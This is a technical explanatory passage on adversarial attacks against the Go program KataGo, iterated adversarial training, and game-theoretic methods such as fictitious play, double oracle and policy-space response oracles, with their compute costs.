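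Much of this resistance depended on search. With only 4 visits, the victims remained vulnerable in every round. During round 9, the victim's win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%, while at 300 visits, the usual measure, it stayed around 97%. The network was therefore still learning something about the attack after the win rate at 300 visits had stopped rising.

The final adversary, $a_9$, then beat $v_9$ in 59% of games when $v_9$ used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. $a_9$ had trained only against a victim using up to 512 visits, so the attack also worked against a victim searching 128 times as much. $a_0$ had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. The nine rounds therefore made $v_9$ harder to beat, but it still often lost to an adversary that any competent amateur could beat.

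$a_9$ had the advantage of being trained last. A tenth round of defence would very likely have produced a victim that beat it, as each earlier round had done against the adversary of its time. The researchers therefore also trained two adversaries that had never played any of the intermediate victims, which is closer to what an outside attacker would do with a finished program.

They started the first of these, the atari adversary, from an early version of $a_0$ that could beat KataGo only at a single visit and didn't yet use rings. It still found a ring attack and won 81% of games against $v_9$ at 512 visits. It needed less training to win most of its games at 256 visits than $a_0$ had needed against the undefended KataGo.

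This adversary gets the victim to build its ring partly out of bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays in one of those points, the owner plays in the other and the stones stay connected, so it is normally a good shape. In one game on the project's web page, *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary spends more than 100 moves enclosing the ring. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, which means the victim could capture them on its next move. The adversary then threatens to cut the joints. The victim keeps connecting them, as it normally should, but each connection uses up one of the ring's liberties. The victim makes its last mistake on move 222, and the adversary captures the whole ring on move 223. Capturing almost any of the stones in atari would have saved the ring.

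The second, the stall adversary, started from the finished version of $a_0$ and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It passes on its first few turns. When it plays Black, White could respond by passing and win immediately on komi, the points White receives for moving second, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats the attack when the adversary plays Black, but the researchers expect that an adversary trained with the setting off would have found another ring attack. They suggest a few ways passing might help, such as by making the position unfamiliar to the victim, but are unsure whether any of these matters.

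When the victim used 4,096 visits a move, the atari adversary won 4% of games and the stall adversary 5%. The adversaries' larger search budget does not explain their earlier success well. They had used 600 visits a move against the victim's 512, but the stall adversary won just as often with 64, and the atari adversary won 13% of games with no search at all.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are harder to interpret. Both adversaries had stopped improving, but this doesn't prove that $v_9$ is hard to exploit when it searches this much, because $a_9$ had already exploited it at those settings. Tseng and colleagues point out that $a_0$ made little progress for a long time before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visits. The atari adversary might have been about to do the same, or it might never have improved again.

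### The loss of ordinary strength

The undefended KataGo network beat $v_9$ in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Across their matches at various visit counts, Tseng and colleagues estimated that $v_9$ was 107 points weaker on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected results. The usual formula gives the stronger player

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-107/400}}\approx 0.65$$

of the points, close to what the match produced. The loss is noticeable but leaves $v_9$ far above any human player.

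This is higher than the 59% win rate that $a_9$ managed at the same setting. Since a good ordinary opponent did better, $a_9$'s win rate is not remarkable in itself. The way $a_9$ wins shows that it exploits a flaw, because it captures a ring that an amateur would have saved. More search also helped $v_9$ less against $a_9$ than it would have helped against a copy of itself.

Go does not require a program to become weaker to become more robust, since an equilibrium policy would be both unexploitable and at least as strong as any opponent. The victim's loss of strength must come from how it trained or from how much a network of its size can learn.

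Preliminary tests give some support to the idea that the games against adversaries caused the 107-point drop, since training on more of them weakened the victim. However, the self-play games had changed too. To keep the code simple, the researchers turned off many of KataGo's usual features, including handicap games and branching off to try alternative moves. They also gave the victim only 300 visits a move, far fewer than KataGo's main run used for the moves it recorded. They did not train a comparison network on the simplified self-play alone, so these changes could have caused part or even most of the drop.

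Play among these strong programs is also non-transitive. The undefended network usually beats $v_9$, $v_9$ beats $a_0$ almost every time, and $a_0$ beats the undefended network in 97% of their games. If the researchers had judged the defence by ordinary playing strength, they would have preferred the undefended network to $v_9$.

### Why nine rounds were not enough

One explanation is that the victim needed more rounds. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding it, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Finding attacks was the bottleneck in each round, so they propose looking for faster ways to do it. But their results don't show the attacks running out, since the adversary improved faster in round 9 than in rounds 5, 6 or 8.

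The adversaries from those three rounds did poorly against victims using 16 visits or more. The researchers doubt that $v_5$, $v_6$ and $v_8$ were unusually robust, because $a_9$ beat all three even when they searched heavily. They think it more likely that the adversaries were stuck in local optima, refining the first attack that partly worked when a better one existed.

A simpler possibility is that two of the three, $a_6$ and $a_8$, might have improved with a little more training. The researchers stopped both at around 230 million steps. In round 7, they had planned to stop $a_7$ after 200 million steps, but its win rate began rising noticeably faster at 190 million, so they let it continue to 372 million. The round 5 adversary, $a_5$, is a better example of one that was really stuck, since it trained for 535 million steps and never got past a victim using 32 visits.

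Whatever the cause, the next victims had little to learn from the weak adversaries, most clearly in round 9. The victim was already winning about 97% of its training games against $a_8$ when that round began, so its existing defence was enough in most of them. Over the nine rounds, $v_9$ had faced fewer than nine serious challenges, and the last round of defence was among the least demanding.

Another explanation is that the attacks were too similar. Every adversary from $a_0$ to $a_9$ captured a ring, and each began as a copy of the one before, so training did little to push it toward other attacks. The starting point can't fully explain the similarity, because the atari adversary began without rings and ended up using them. Rings may have remained the easiest weakness to find. The runner's second adversary, by contrast, had to switch from confusing its victim to tripping it.

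$v_9$ kept losing rings, which suggests that lack of variety was not the only problem. If it had been, $v_9$ should have been good at defending rings and bad at defending against something new. The stall adversary's success is especially hard to explain this way, because the group inside its ring looks much like the one $a_0$ used, which the victim had trained against in the first round.

That leaves the possibility, to which Tseng and colleagues give considerable weight, that the victim learned each version of the attack without learning what they had in common. They observe that existing training methods for Go programs don't generalise from a limited number of attacks, although a person who knew how to beat one of these adversaries would almost certainly know how to beat the rest. Their second proposal is to find training methods that generalise better, so that the victim needs fewer examples.

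This also qualifies the argument that self-play fails because it reaches too few positions. Large rings are rare in ordinary KataGo games, but in this experiment 18% of the victim's games were against an opponent trying to make one. Over nine rounds, those games supplied roughly 6 million of the 64 million training positions, although many come from before the ring had formed. The rarity of rings therefore can't explain why $v_9$ still misjudged them. The particular kinds of ring that $a_9$ and the atari adversary built may have been rare even in this data, but if that is why the victim failed, it would need practice with every kind, and there could be very many.

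It isn't possible to tell from this experiment how much each explanation contributed. It was a single run, with one adversary in each round and one size of victim network, and the researchers adjusted the adversary's training as they went. Poor generalisation and similar attacks are particularly hard to separate, because a victim that faced different rings in turn could get by with a separate fix for each, even if it might have had to learn the general rule had it faced ten at once. A direct test would keep the number of adversary games fixed and vary the number of distinct adversaries. The researchers didn't try this, and it would have required several good adversaries per round when they were struggling to train one.

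## How policy-space response oracles work and how they differ from both

In the nine-round experiment, each adversary trained against the newest victim, and each victim trained against the newest adversary. This kind of schedule can fail even in a game small enough that coverage isn't a problem. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players take turns switching to the best response to each other's latest strategy. If the first plays rock, the second switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, and so on forever. Each switch wins every round against the opponent's latest strategy, but every strategy in the sequence has an exploitability of 1, so neither player ever becomes harder to beat.

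This is cycling, and it happens because each response takes account of only one opponent. Narrow coverage is not the cause, since the players meet all three strategies repeatedly, so more games or more exploration would not help. Tseng and colleagues saw little cycling in their experiment, probably because the victims' training data still included games from every earlier round.

### Responding to the average

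Fictitious play follows the same procedure, except that each player responds to the average of all the opponent's strategies so far instead of the latest one. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the method goes back to a 1951 paper by Brown, and Robinson proved soon afterwards that the average strategies converge to an optimal solution.

If both players start with rock, the best response is paper. Against a history of half rock and half paper, the best response is still paper, because it wins half the rounds and draws the rest, while scissors wins half and loses half. After one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper. If the players break such ties by switching strategy, they then play scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on.

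The individual strategies still cycle, but their average gets steadily closer to playing all three equally often. After 12 rounds it consists of four rocks, five papers and three scissors. The best response to that mixture is scissors, which gains only 1/12 a round. With this way of settling ties, the average after $n$ rounds has an exploitability of $1/n$. The strategy a player would use next is still pure, with an exploitability of 1.

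Fictitious play also works with learned policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a variant that allows approximate best responses and has similar guarantees. One network learns these responses through reinforcement learning, and a second learns to imitate the player's average behaviour.

Results of this kind are why people hope self-play will end in an unexploitable policy, but KataGo's training differs from fictitious play in both ways that matter here. Its opponent in each game is the current network, and its developer releases a recent network rather than an average over the whole run. KataGo does learn from a window of games by recent versions, but in those games the old networks played themselves, so the current network never has to beat them.

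### Games where improvement goes in circles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, set out when self-play can be expected to work. They call a game transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and the score of agent $v$ against agent $w$ is simply the difference:

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

In such a game an agent could train against any fixed opponent, because any change that improves its score against one opponent improves its score equally against all the others. If ratings determine the chance of winning, as in the Elo system, a weak opponent becomes useless for training once the agent beats it nearly every time. Self-play solves that problem by supplying an opponent of equal strength. It relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

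At the other extreme is a cyclic game, where every agent's average score against all the others is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game, in which each agent is a point $(v_1,v_2)$ on a disc and scores

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1$$

The agent at the centre draws with every other agent, so it is the equilibrium. On a disc of radius 1, an agent at distance $r$ from the centre has an exploitability of $r$, since the best response to it is the agent on the edge a quarter turn away.

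Suppose an agent improves by self-play, taking a small step in the direction that most quickly raises its score against its current self. That direction is $(v_2,-v_1)$, at a right angle to the line from the centre. After a step of $\eta$ times this vector, the new agent beats the old one by $\eta r^2$, but its squared distance from the centre has grown from $r^2$ to $r^2(1+\eta^2)$. Each new agent therefore beats the previous one but is more exploitable. The agent spirals outward until it reaches the edge, then circles there.

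A developer can't tell from a few agents how much of this to expect. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would think rock was useless until they saw scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks inferior may always be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. This is one reason to keep old policies, including those that now lose to all the others.

### Whether cycles disappear among strong players

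Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that in the games people enjoy, weak players can beat one another in endless cycles, while among strong players the better one usually wins. If strength is the height and the amount of cycling is the width, the game looks like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow both at the top and at the bottom, where agents are trying to lose.

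"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle is very large. In Go, each player can use its half of the board to encode an identity number in the order in which it places its stones. Each then reads the other's number and consults a prearranged table to decide who will win. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle, and the board has room for a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, all of which are very bad at Go.

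The narrow top is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested on several games. For each game, they created about 1,000 agents from standard search programs by varying the search depth and random seed, and recorded in a table how each agent did against every other. They set aside the agents used in an equilibrium of this table as the strongest group, then repeated the process with the rest. In real games, including Go on a 3×3 board, the groups were largest at middling strength and smaller near the top. This shape didn't appear in Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists often study, in which players divide troops between battlefields.

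If the hypothesis is right, a program that is already strong needs few different opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues show that when a population includes every policy in a group, any new policy that beats the whole population must belong to a stronger group. As the groups shrink, the population can shrink too, and once no cycles remain, self-play alone would be enough.

KataGo fits this picture badly. Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet most amateurs beat the adversary. The paper presents this as significant non-transitivity at a level where there should be little. If the adversary always beat KataGo, KataGo always beat an amateur and the amateur always beat the adversary, an equilibrium among the three would use each a third of the time. Czarnecki's procedure would then put KataGo and the amateur in the same group.

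The theorems still hold, because they concern whole groups and apply to any finite game, but the hypothesis is harder to defend as a guide to training. The evidence for Go came from search programs that were trying to win or lose in general. None had trained to beat one particular opponent, so the sample was unlikely to contain anything like the KataGo adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues did warn that reinforcement learning may find very weak strategies that happen to beat the required opponents, and they mentioned exploits that people had found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

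### From double oracle to PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past strategy equal weight, even one that is no longer worth preparing for. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game. Each player starts with a few strategies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to these strategies, then finds each player's best response to that equilibrium among all strategies in the full game. It adds the two responses and solves the enlarged game.

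The procedure stops when neither player can find a strategy that does better. The equilibrium of the small game is then also an equilibrium of the whole game, because the search for a better response covered every strategy. In a finite game the procedure must eventually stop, since every round before the last adds a new strategy. Ideally, it stops long before it has added them all.

Double oracle needs exact payoffs and exact best responses, which nobody can compute for a large game. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) instead estimated the payoffs from simulated games and used reinforcement learning to train policies as approximate best responses. They also allowed ways of weighting the population other than an equilibrium. They called the method policy-space response oracles, where an oracle is the procedure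 that supplies the response.

For a game like Go, where the players can swap colours, one population can serve both sides. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with a small population, such as a single policy that moves at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Compute the meta-strategy $\sigma$ from the table, giving each policy in the population a probability.
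4. Freeze the population and train a new policy against it. Before each game, draw one opponent according to $\sigma$ and use it for the whole game.
5. Measure how much the new policy wins against the mixture. Stop if the gain is below a chosen threshold or the computing budget has run out.
6. Otherwise add the new policy to the population, play the games needed to complete the table and return to step 3.

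If $u(\pi,\pi_j)$ is the average payoff of policy $\pi$ against the $j$-th of the $K$ policies in the population, the training in step 4 aims for

$$\pi'\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma_j\,u(\pi,\pi_j)$$

Freezing the opponents makes this an ordinary single-agent learning problem, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used. In self-play, by contrast, the opponent changes as the agent learns.

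The measurement in step 5 also estimates exploitability. The value of a symmetric zero-sum game is 0, so the mixture's exploitability equals the amount that a true best response wins against the mixture. An approximate best response gives a lower bound, for the same reason that an adversary does.

The payoff table stays small even when the game is large, because its size depends only on the number of policies. A population of ten policies has 45 pairings, whether the game is rock-paper-scissors or Go. The table defines a smaller game, which Zhang and colleagues call the meta-game because its players choose among whole policies instead of individual moves.

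### Rock-paper-scissors from a single strategy

Starting from rock alone, with exact best responses and an equilibrium as the meta-strategy, PSRO goes through three rounds:

| Population | Meta-strategy | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | All rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None gains anything | 0 |

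Exploitability stays at 1 after the first addition, so PSRO appears to have gained nothing from that round. In the second round, rock has a probability of zero because paper beats it, but it remains in the population. When scissors joins a round later, the payoff table includes rock's win against it, so the equilibrium gives rock a positive probability again. Iterated best response would have moved on to scissors alone at that stage and then to rock alone.

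A uniform average, by contrast, can keep scissors out of the population. The first response to rock is again paper, and the best response to an equal mix of rock and paper is also paper, with a gain of 0.5. If the program discards duplicates, the population stays at rock and paper. If it keeps them, the average shifts towards paper until scissors becomes the best response, and the procedure is fictitious play.

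The example may overstate the equilibrium's advantage in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues found that responding to a uniform average did about as well as responding to the equilibrium in their two test games. Reinforcement learning also seldom produces an exact duplicate.

### What the choice of meta-strategy changes

Lanctot and colleagues show that several older procedures are special cases of PSRO. To include them all, they let the meta-strategy give weight to the opponent's policy that is still in training:

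| Procedure | Weight on the finished policies | Weight on the policy still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reinforcement learning | 0 | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 1 on the newest, 0 on the rest | 0 |
| Fictitious play | $1/K$ on each | 0 |
| Double oracle | An equilibrium of the payoff table | 0 |

In independent reinforcement learning, each player treats the other as part of its environment. If both players share one network, this is self-play. Self-play and double oracle can therefore be two settings of one algorithm, if the amount of training per response can also vary.

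Iterated adversarial training lies between self-play and PSRO. In the Go experiment, the adversary trained only against the newest frozen victim, which is iterated best response. The victim trained against a mixture of the newest frozen adversary and itself. Gleave's description of the procedure as "closer to" PSRO is fair in this sense, but it did not use a payoff table to choose opponents, and the victims did not train against earlier adversaries again.

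The results of that experiment show what difference a table could make. The undefended KataGo network beat the final victim, $v_9$, in 66% of games, $v_9$ beat the first adversary, $a_0$, almost every time (treated here as always), and $a_0$ beat the undefended network in 97%. In a cycle of three, an equilibrium gives each policy a weight proportional to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the winning share minus the losing share:

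| Policy | Margin between the other two | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo | 1.00 | 44% |
| $v_9$ | 0.94 | 42% |
| $a_0$ | 0.32 | 14% |

With only these three policies in its population, PSRO would train the next policy against the undefended network in 44% of its games, because $v_9$ usually loses to that network. Uniform weights would give each policy a third of the games, and iterated best response would use only one of the three. In the actual experiment, $v_9$ never played the undefended network during training, so nothing directly penalised it for becoming weaker at ordinary play.

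An equilibrium can also leave out too many policies. If one policy beats all the others, it receives all the weight, and the next policy trains against it alone. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium can't generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. As a compromise, they guarantee every policy a small minimum probability. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a remedy for overfitting to the small game's equilibrium and lists several others, such as mixing the equilibrium with a uniform distribution.

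### The three methods side by side

The table below compares self-play as KataGo uses it, iterated adversarial training as in the nine-round experiment, and PSRO in its standard form.

| | Self-play | Iterated adversarial training | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents faced | The current copy of the agent | For the adversary, the newest frozen victim; for the victim, the newest frozen adversary and itself | A weighted mixture of frozen policies |
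| What it remembers | Recent game records and whatever the network retains | The same, with records from every round in the victim's case | Every policy and the payoff table |
| How far each response trains | A small step before the opponent changes | Until the win rate levels off or reaches a target, or training hits a limit | Towards a best response, often for a fixed amount of training |
| What it outputs | The latest network | The latest victim | A population with a probability for each policy |

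The row on memory shows the clearest difference, because a stored policy can play new games, unlike a stored record. If an old opponent became dangerous again, PSRO's updated payoff table would show it, and the meta-strategy could then give that opponent weight again.

PSRO also has no fixed division between adversary and victim. Every policy that enters the population has trained to beat others, and later policies train to beat it. This matters in Go, where the response to a strong program may be a poor player that knows one trick. The response to a mixture of the two has to play reasonable Go and avoid the trick.

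Training length distinguishes PSRO less sharply, because step 4 of the algorithm doesn't specify it. If PSRO stopped training each response after a few updates, it would look more like self-play against a pool of old versions. Step 4 also doesn't specify where each new policy starts. Lanctot and colleagues describe starting from scratch, so each policy has to relearn the basics, while Balduzzi and colleagues continue from the latest agent.

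### Where the guarantee breaks down

When PSRO uses an equilibrium as its meta-strategy, it has the same guarantee as double oracle. Bighashdel and colleagues state that in a finite game it will reach an equilibrium given enough rounds, as long as the oracle has some chance of finding a beneficial response whenever one exists. Go is finite, so the guarantee applies in principle.

The condition can fail in practice without anyone noticing. Suppose the oracle in rock-paper-scissors can't learn scissors. Once the population contains rock and paper, the meta-strategy is all paper and the oracle finds no improvement. PSRO then stops with an estimated exploitability of 0 when the true value is 1.

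Something similar happened in Go, where the round 5 adversary got stuck against a victim that the final adversary later beat. If a PSRO run had relied on the round 5 adversary, that victim would have seemed much harder to exploit than it was. Bighashdel and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for a mixture that nobody has beaten with the computation available. The term accurately describes anything PSRO could produce in a game as large as Go.

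Even with perfect best responses, the mixture can become more exploitable before it improves. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies, here called A, B and C. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A and C draw. If both players start with A, double oracle adds B and then puts all the weight on it, because B beats A. But B can lose by 2, to C, while A could lose by only 1. The paper adds the two players' exploitabilities, so the total rises from 2 to 4.

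The equilibrium of the small game is a poor guide here because it assumes that the opponent also has only A and B to choose from. Their alternative, anytime double oracle, restricts one player to the population and lets the other use any strategy in the game. It then picks the mixture of A and B with the best worst case. If it plays A with probability $p$, B gains $p$ against it and C gains $2(1-p)$. The two are equal when $p=2/3$, so neither gains more than 2/3:

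| Population | Double oracle plays | Exploitability per player | Anytime double oracle plays | Exploitability per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| A, B | B | 2 | A two thirds of the time, B one third | 2/3 |
| A, B, C | C | 0 | C | 0 |

The exploitability of anytime double oracle can never rise. In each round it plays the mixture that achieves

$$\max_{\pi_1\in\Delta(\Pi_t)}\;\min_{\pi_2}\;v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

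where $\Delta(\Pi_t)$ is the set of all mixtures of the policies in the population at round $t$, and $\pi_2$ can be any policy. Adding a policy enlarges the set of available mixtures, and the old mixture is still in it, so the best worst case can't get any worse. In a nine-strategy version of the example, double oracle's exploitability rose in every round but the last.

This requires solving a game in which one player can use any strategy, which is as hard for Go as finding a perfect best response. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution by training one responder throughout the round while shifting the meta-strategy's weights to reduce each weakness the responder finds. At the end of the round, the responder joins the population.

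McAleer and colleagues say that this version lacks the theoretical guarantees of the exact one. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) describes it as guaranteed not to increase exploitability "up to approximation error". The two statements are compatible, but the approximation error includes everything the responder fails to find, so the guarantee means little if the responder is poor.

In experiments, anytime PSRO's exploitability tended to stay level or fall. In a simple game with continuous actions, PSRO took about 5 million games to become as hard to exploit as the random policy it started from, while anytime PSRO rarely got worse. The advantage was smaller in Leduc poker when both methods used neural networks. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes another variant and proves that it improves steadily.

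These results matter to anyone who has to stop early, as everyone does in Go. PSRO puts all the weight on a new policy if it beats every other policy in the population, even though no oracle has trained against it yet. In the nine-round experiment, $v_9$ was in a similar position until $a_9$ trained against it.

### What a population can do for a Go program

Rock-paper-scissors needs a mixed strategy because the players choose at the same time, and anyone who always makes the same choice is easy to beat. Optimal play in Go doesn't require one, because the players move in turn and see the whole board. With unlimited computation, one could work backwards from the end of the game to find a best move in every position, and a policy that always played those moves would have an exploitability of 0. Czarnecki and colleagues also note in passing that anyone able to search the full game tree could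 solve the game.

Until someone finds that solution, a mixture of flawed programs may be harder to beat than any one of them. Suppose two programs each lose to a different attack. An adversary that has to commit to one attack without knowing which program it faces will succeed half the time. But in Go, the adversary can observe its opponent over many moves. If it can tell the programs apart early enough, it can choose the right attack every time, and the mixture gives no protection.

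For Go, the population is mainly useful as a set of training opponents, and the goal is one policy that can handle all of them. PSRO doesn't automatically produce that policy, because its newest member has learned to beat a particular mixture of opponents and may have weaknesses they didn't exploit. For example, scissors is the best response to a population that plays only paper, but it always loses to rock. A larger population also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn what similar attacks have in common.

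PSRO can bring new positions into training. If $d_{\pi',\pi_j}(s)$ is the share of games between the new policy and the $j$-th member of the population that reach position $s$, the state distribution is

$$d(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma_j\,d_{\pi',\pi_j}(s)$$

A position appears in training only if play between the new policy and an opponent with nonzero weight reaches it. A hundred old KataGo networks that all avoid rings would add little, because they would share the same gap. In PSRO, the policy in training would have to build the first ring.

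That policy does have an advantage over a program in self-play. It learns the value of positions from its own results against frozen opponents, as a separately trained adversary does, so it can learn to rate a ring correctly even when those opponents don't. This helps only if it tries the ring often enough to win with it.

The attack on KataGo shows that the way the new policy trains can matter a lot. Wang and colleagues started their adversary from random parameters, partly so that it would learn to exploit KataGo's weaknesses and not simply become a better Go player. A new policy that continues from the latest strong one, as in Balduzzi's version of PSRO, may be more likely to simply become a better player. But a random network loses almost every game against KataGo at first, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs against earlier, weaker versions of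 KataGo first, then raised the victim's strength.

Their first adversary found only the passing trick, which was evidently easier to discover than the ring attack. An adversary found the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick with a hand-written rule and trained against KataGo again. A best response only has to win, so once it has one reliable exploit, training puts little pressure on it to find another.

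Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might automatically discover strategies like the ring attack and train agents to resist them, though they did not test this. With KataGo, PSRO would first have to find the passing trick and produce a policy that resisted it, then train another response for long enough to find the ring attack.

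## What repeated best responses cost

In 2022 Gleave claimed, without giving a figure, that repeatedly training best responses takes far more computation than training the approximate best responses in self-play. In practice both kinds are approximate, and they differ in how long each response trains before its opponent changes. Self-play changes the opponent after every small step, whereas iterated adversarial training and PSRO hold it fixed for a long training run.

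If round $r$ takes $k_r$ training steps at an average cost of $c_r$ each, the training costs

$$C=\sum_{r=1}^{R}k_r\,c_r$$

Self-play has a very large number of rounds $R$ and a very small $k_r$, while the other two methods have few rounds and a large $k_r$. A long response is worthwhile only if it finds something that the same number of self-play steps would have missed.

In the nine-round Go experiment, the nine adversaries trained for an average of 399 million steps each, mostly against a single fixed network. KataGo trains in epochs of about 1 million steps, so self-play that replaced its opponent once an epoch would face 399 opponents over the same number of steps. The original KataGo network had trained for 11,841 million steps in all, enough to train only about 30 adversaries at that average.

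### The GPU-day accounts

Tseng and colleagues estimated the computing cost of every round in GPU-days:

| Round | Victim | Adversary | Adversary's cost as a multiple of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 27 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 27 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 149 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 72 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 8 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 25 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 10 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 12 |
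| Total | 282 | 5,114 | 18 |

On average, each round took 31 GPU-days to train the victim and 568 to train the adversary. About 95% of the computing in the nine rounds went into adversaries, which play Go badly and are useful only as opponents. In self-play, all the computing goes into the program that people will use.

Some of the variation comes from choices the researchers made. In round 1, they trained the victim for 61 GPU-days, although its win rate had levelled off after 14. They also suspect they could have skipped the 420 GPU-days spent in round 4 training the adversary against an unfinished version of the victim. Even with both savings, the overall ratio would have been about 20 to 1, so these choices don't explain the imbalance.

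The total for the final victim, $v_9$, includes everything that went into making it:

| Part | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Original KataGo network | 21,681 |
| First adversary, $a_0$ | 2,223 |
| Adversaries $a_1$ to $a_8$ | 4,109 |
| Victims $v_1$ to $v_9$ | 282 |
| Total (the parts add up to one less because of rounding) | 28,296 |

Hardening the network thus added about 31% to its training compute. For a developer who already had $a_0$, which Wang and colleagues had trained for their own paper, the increase would have been about 20%. Neither figure includes the 1,005 GPU-days for $a_9$, the adversary used to test the hardened network.

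An attacker can use much less compute than the defender. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, or 5% of $v_9$'s training compute. The stall adversary took only 211 more GPU-days once $a_0$ existed. Both beat $v_9$ only when it searched moderately. $a_9$ also beat $v_9$ when $v_9$ searched heavily, but it took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of $v_9$'s training compute, because it had trained through every round.

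Within a round, the attacker needs much more training than the defender, but still far less than it takes to build a Go program. Gleave's figure of 0.5% of KataGo's training time was for the passing attack. The first ring adversary needed about 10% as much training as the network it beat.

### Why attacks cost more to find than to fix

The ratio of 18 to 1 comes mostly from how many more steps the adversaries trained for. They trained for 3,587 million steps, 14 times the victims' 256 million. Each million steps also took 1.43 GPU-days for an adversary and 1.10 for a victim, which multiplies the ratio by another 1.3.

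The victim starts each round as a very strong player that mishandles one kind of position, and its games against the adversary repeatedly contain that position. The adversary starts with a plan that the victim has just learned to defeat. In round 4, the researchers first trained the adversary directly against the finished victim at 64 visits. It won 3% of its games, too few to learn much from, and showed no sign of improving. They eventually started it against a victim using 4 visits and raised the number in stages, which worked better.

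Luck also seems to affect how long the search takes. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries from the same starting point against later versions of KataGo, whose developer had already added ring positions to its training. The one attacking the December 2023 network trained for another 1,098 GPU-days. The other needed only 293 to beat the stronger May 2024 network. The researchers suspect that the slower run raised the difficulty too gradually and happened upon a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. They don't think the May network was easier to exploit.

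The higher cost per step has other causes. An adversary learns only from its own moves and not from the victim's, so each game yields about half as many training positions as a self-play game of the same length. The adversary's search also has to predict the victim's replies, and about 300 of its 600 visits a move run the victim's large network. If the victim uses $V$ visits on its own turn, one training position takes about

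$$300+V$$

runs of that network. When the victim trains by self-play at 300 visits, two turns take 600 runs and produce two positions, or 300 runs for each. The costs are nearly equal when the adversary faces a victim using 16 visits, but at 1,024 visits the adversary needs 1,324 runs per position, more than four times as many. These counts leave out the adversary's own small network and the cost of updating either one.

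Rounds 1, 2 and 9, in which the victim reached at least 512 visits, took 1.6 to 1.7 GPU-days per million adversary steps, while most of the others took 1.2 to 1.3. Round 5 also took 1.6, although its victim never used more than 32 visits, so search is not the only factor. To limit compute, the researchers usually required the adversary to win 90% of its games, instead of 75%, before raising a victim's visits beyond about 512.

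### The payoff table

PSRO also has to measure how its policies do against one another. If each player has $n$ policies, the payoff table has $n^2$ entries, and giving each player one more policy adds

$$(n+1)^2-n^2=2n+1$$

If two players each start with one policy and add one per round, the payoff table needs $(T+1)^2$ entries after $T$ rounds. After 50 rounds that is 2,601 entries, 101 of them added in the last round. In a symmetric game with a single shared population, 51 policies make 1,275 pairs of different policies.

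Each entry is an average over many games. With 1,000 games per entry, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, and the 2,601 entries take 2.6 million games in total. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

Filling in the payoff table can take more games than training the policies. In the poker experiments by Zhou and colleagues, each algorithm trained 100 policies for 10,000 games each, or 1 million games. Filling in the table took another 10 million games, 1,000 for each of the 10,000 policy combinations, which was about 91% of the total.

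In Go the proportions would probably be reversed, because each response takes much longer to train. An average adversary's 399 million training steps correspond to about 100 million positions. Assuming 200 positions per game, training one response takes 500,000 games and training 50 takes 25 million. Playing 1,000 games for each of the 1,275 pairings would add about 1.3 million games, or 5% of the total. Their share of the compute would be higher if the policies searched more in those games than in training.

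### How many rounds PSRO may need

Double oracle always finishes in a finite game, but it can take a very long time. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove this with a game in which each player chooses a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. At equilibrium, both players choose the highest number.

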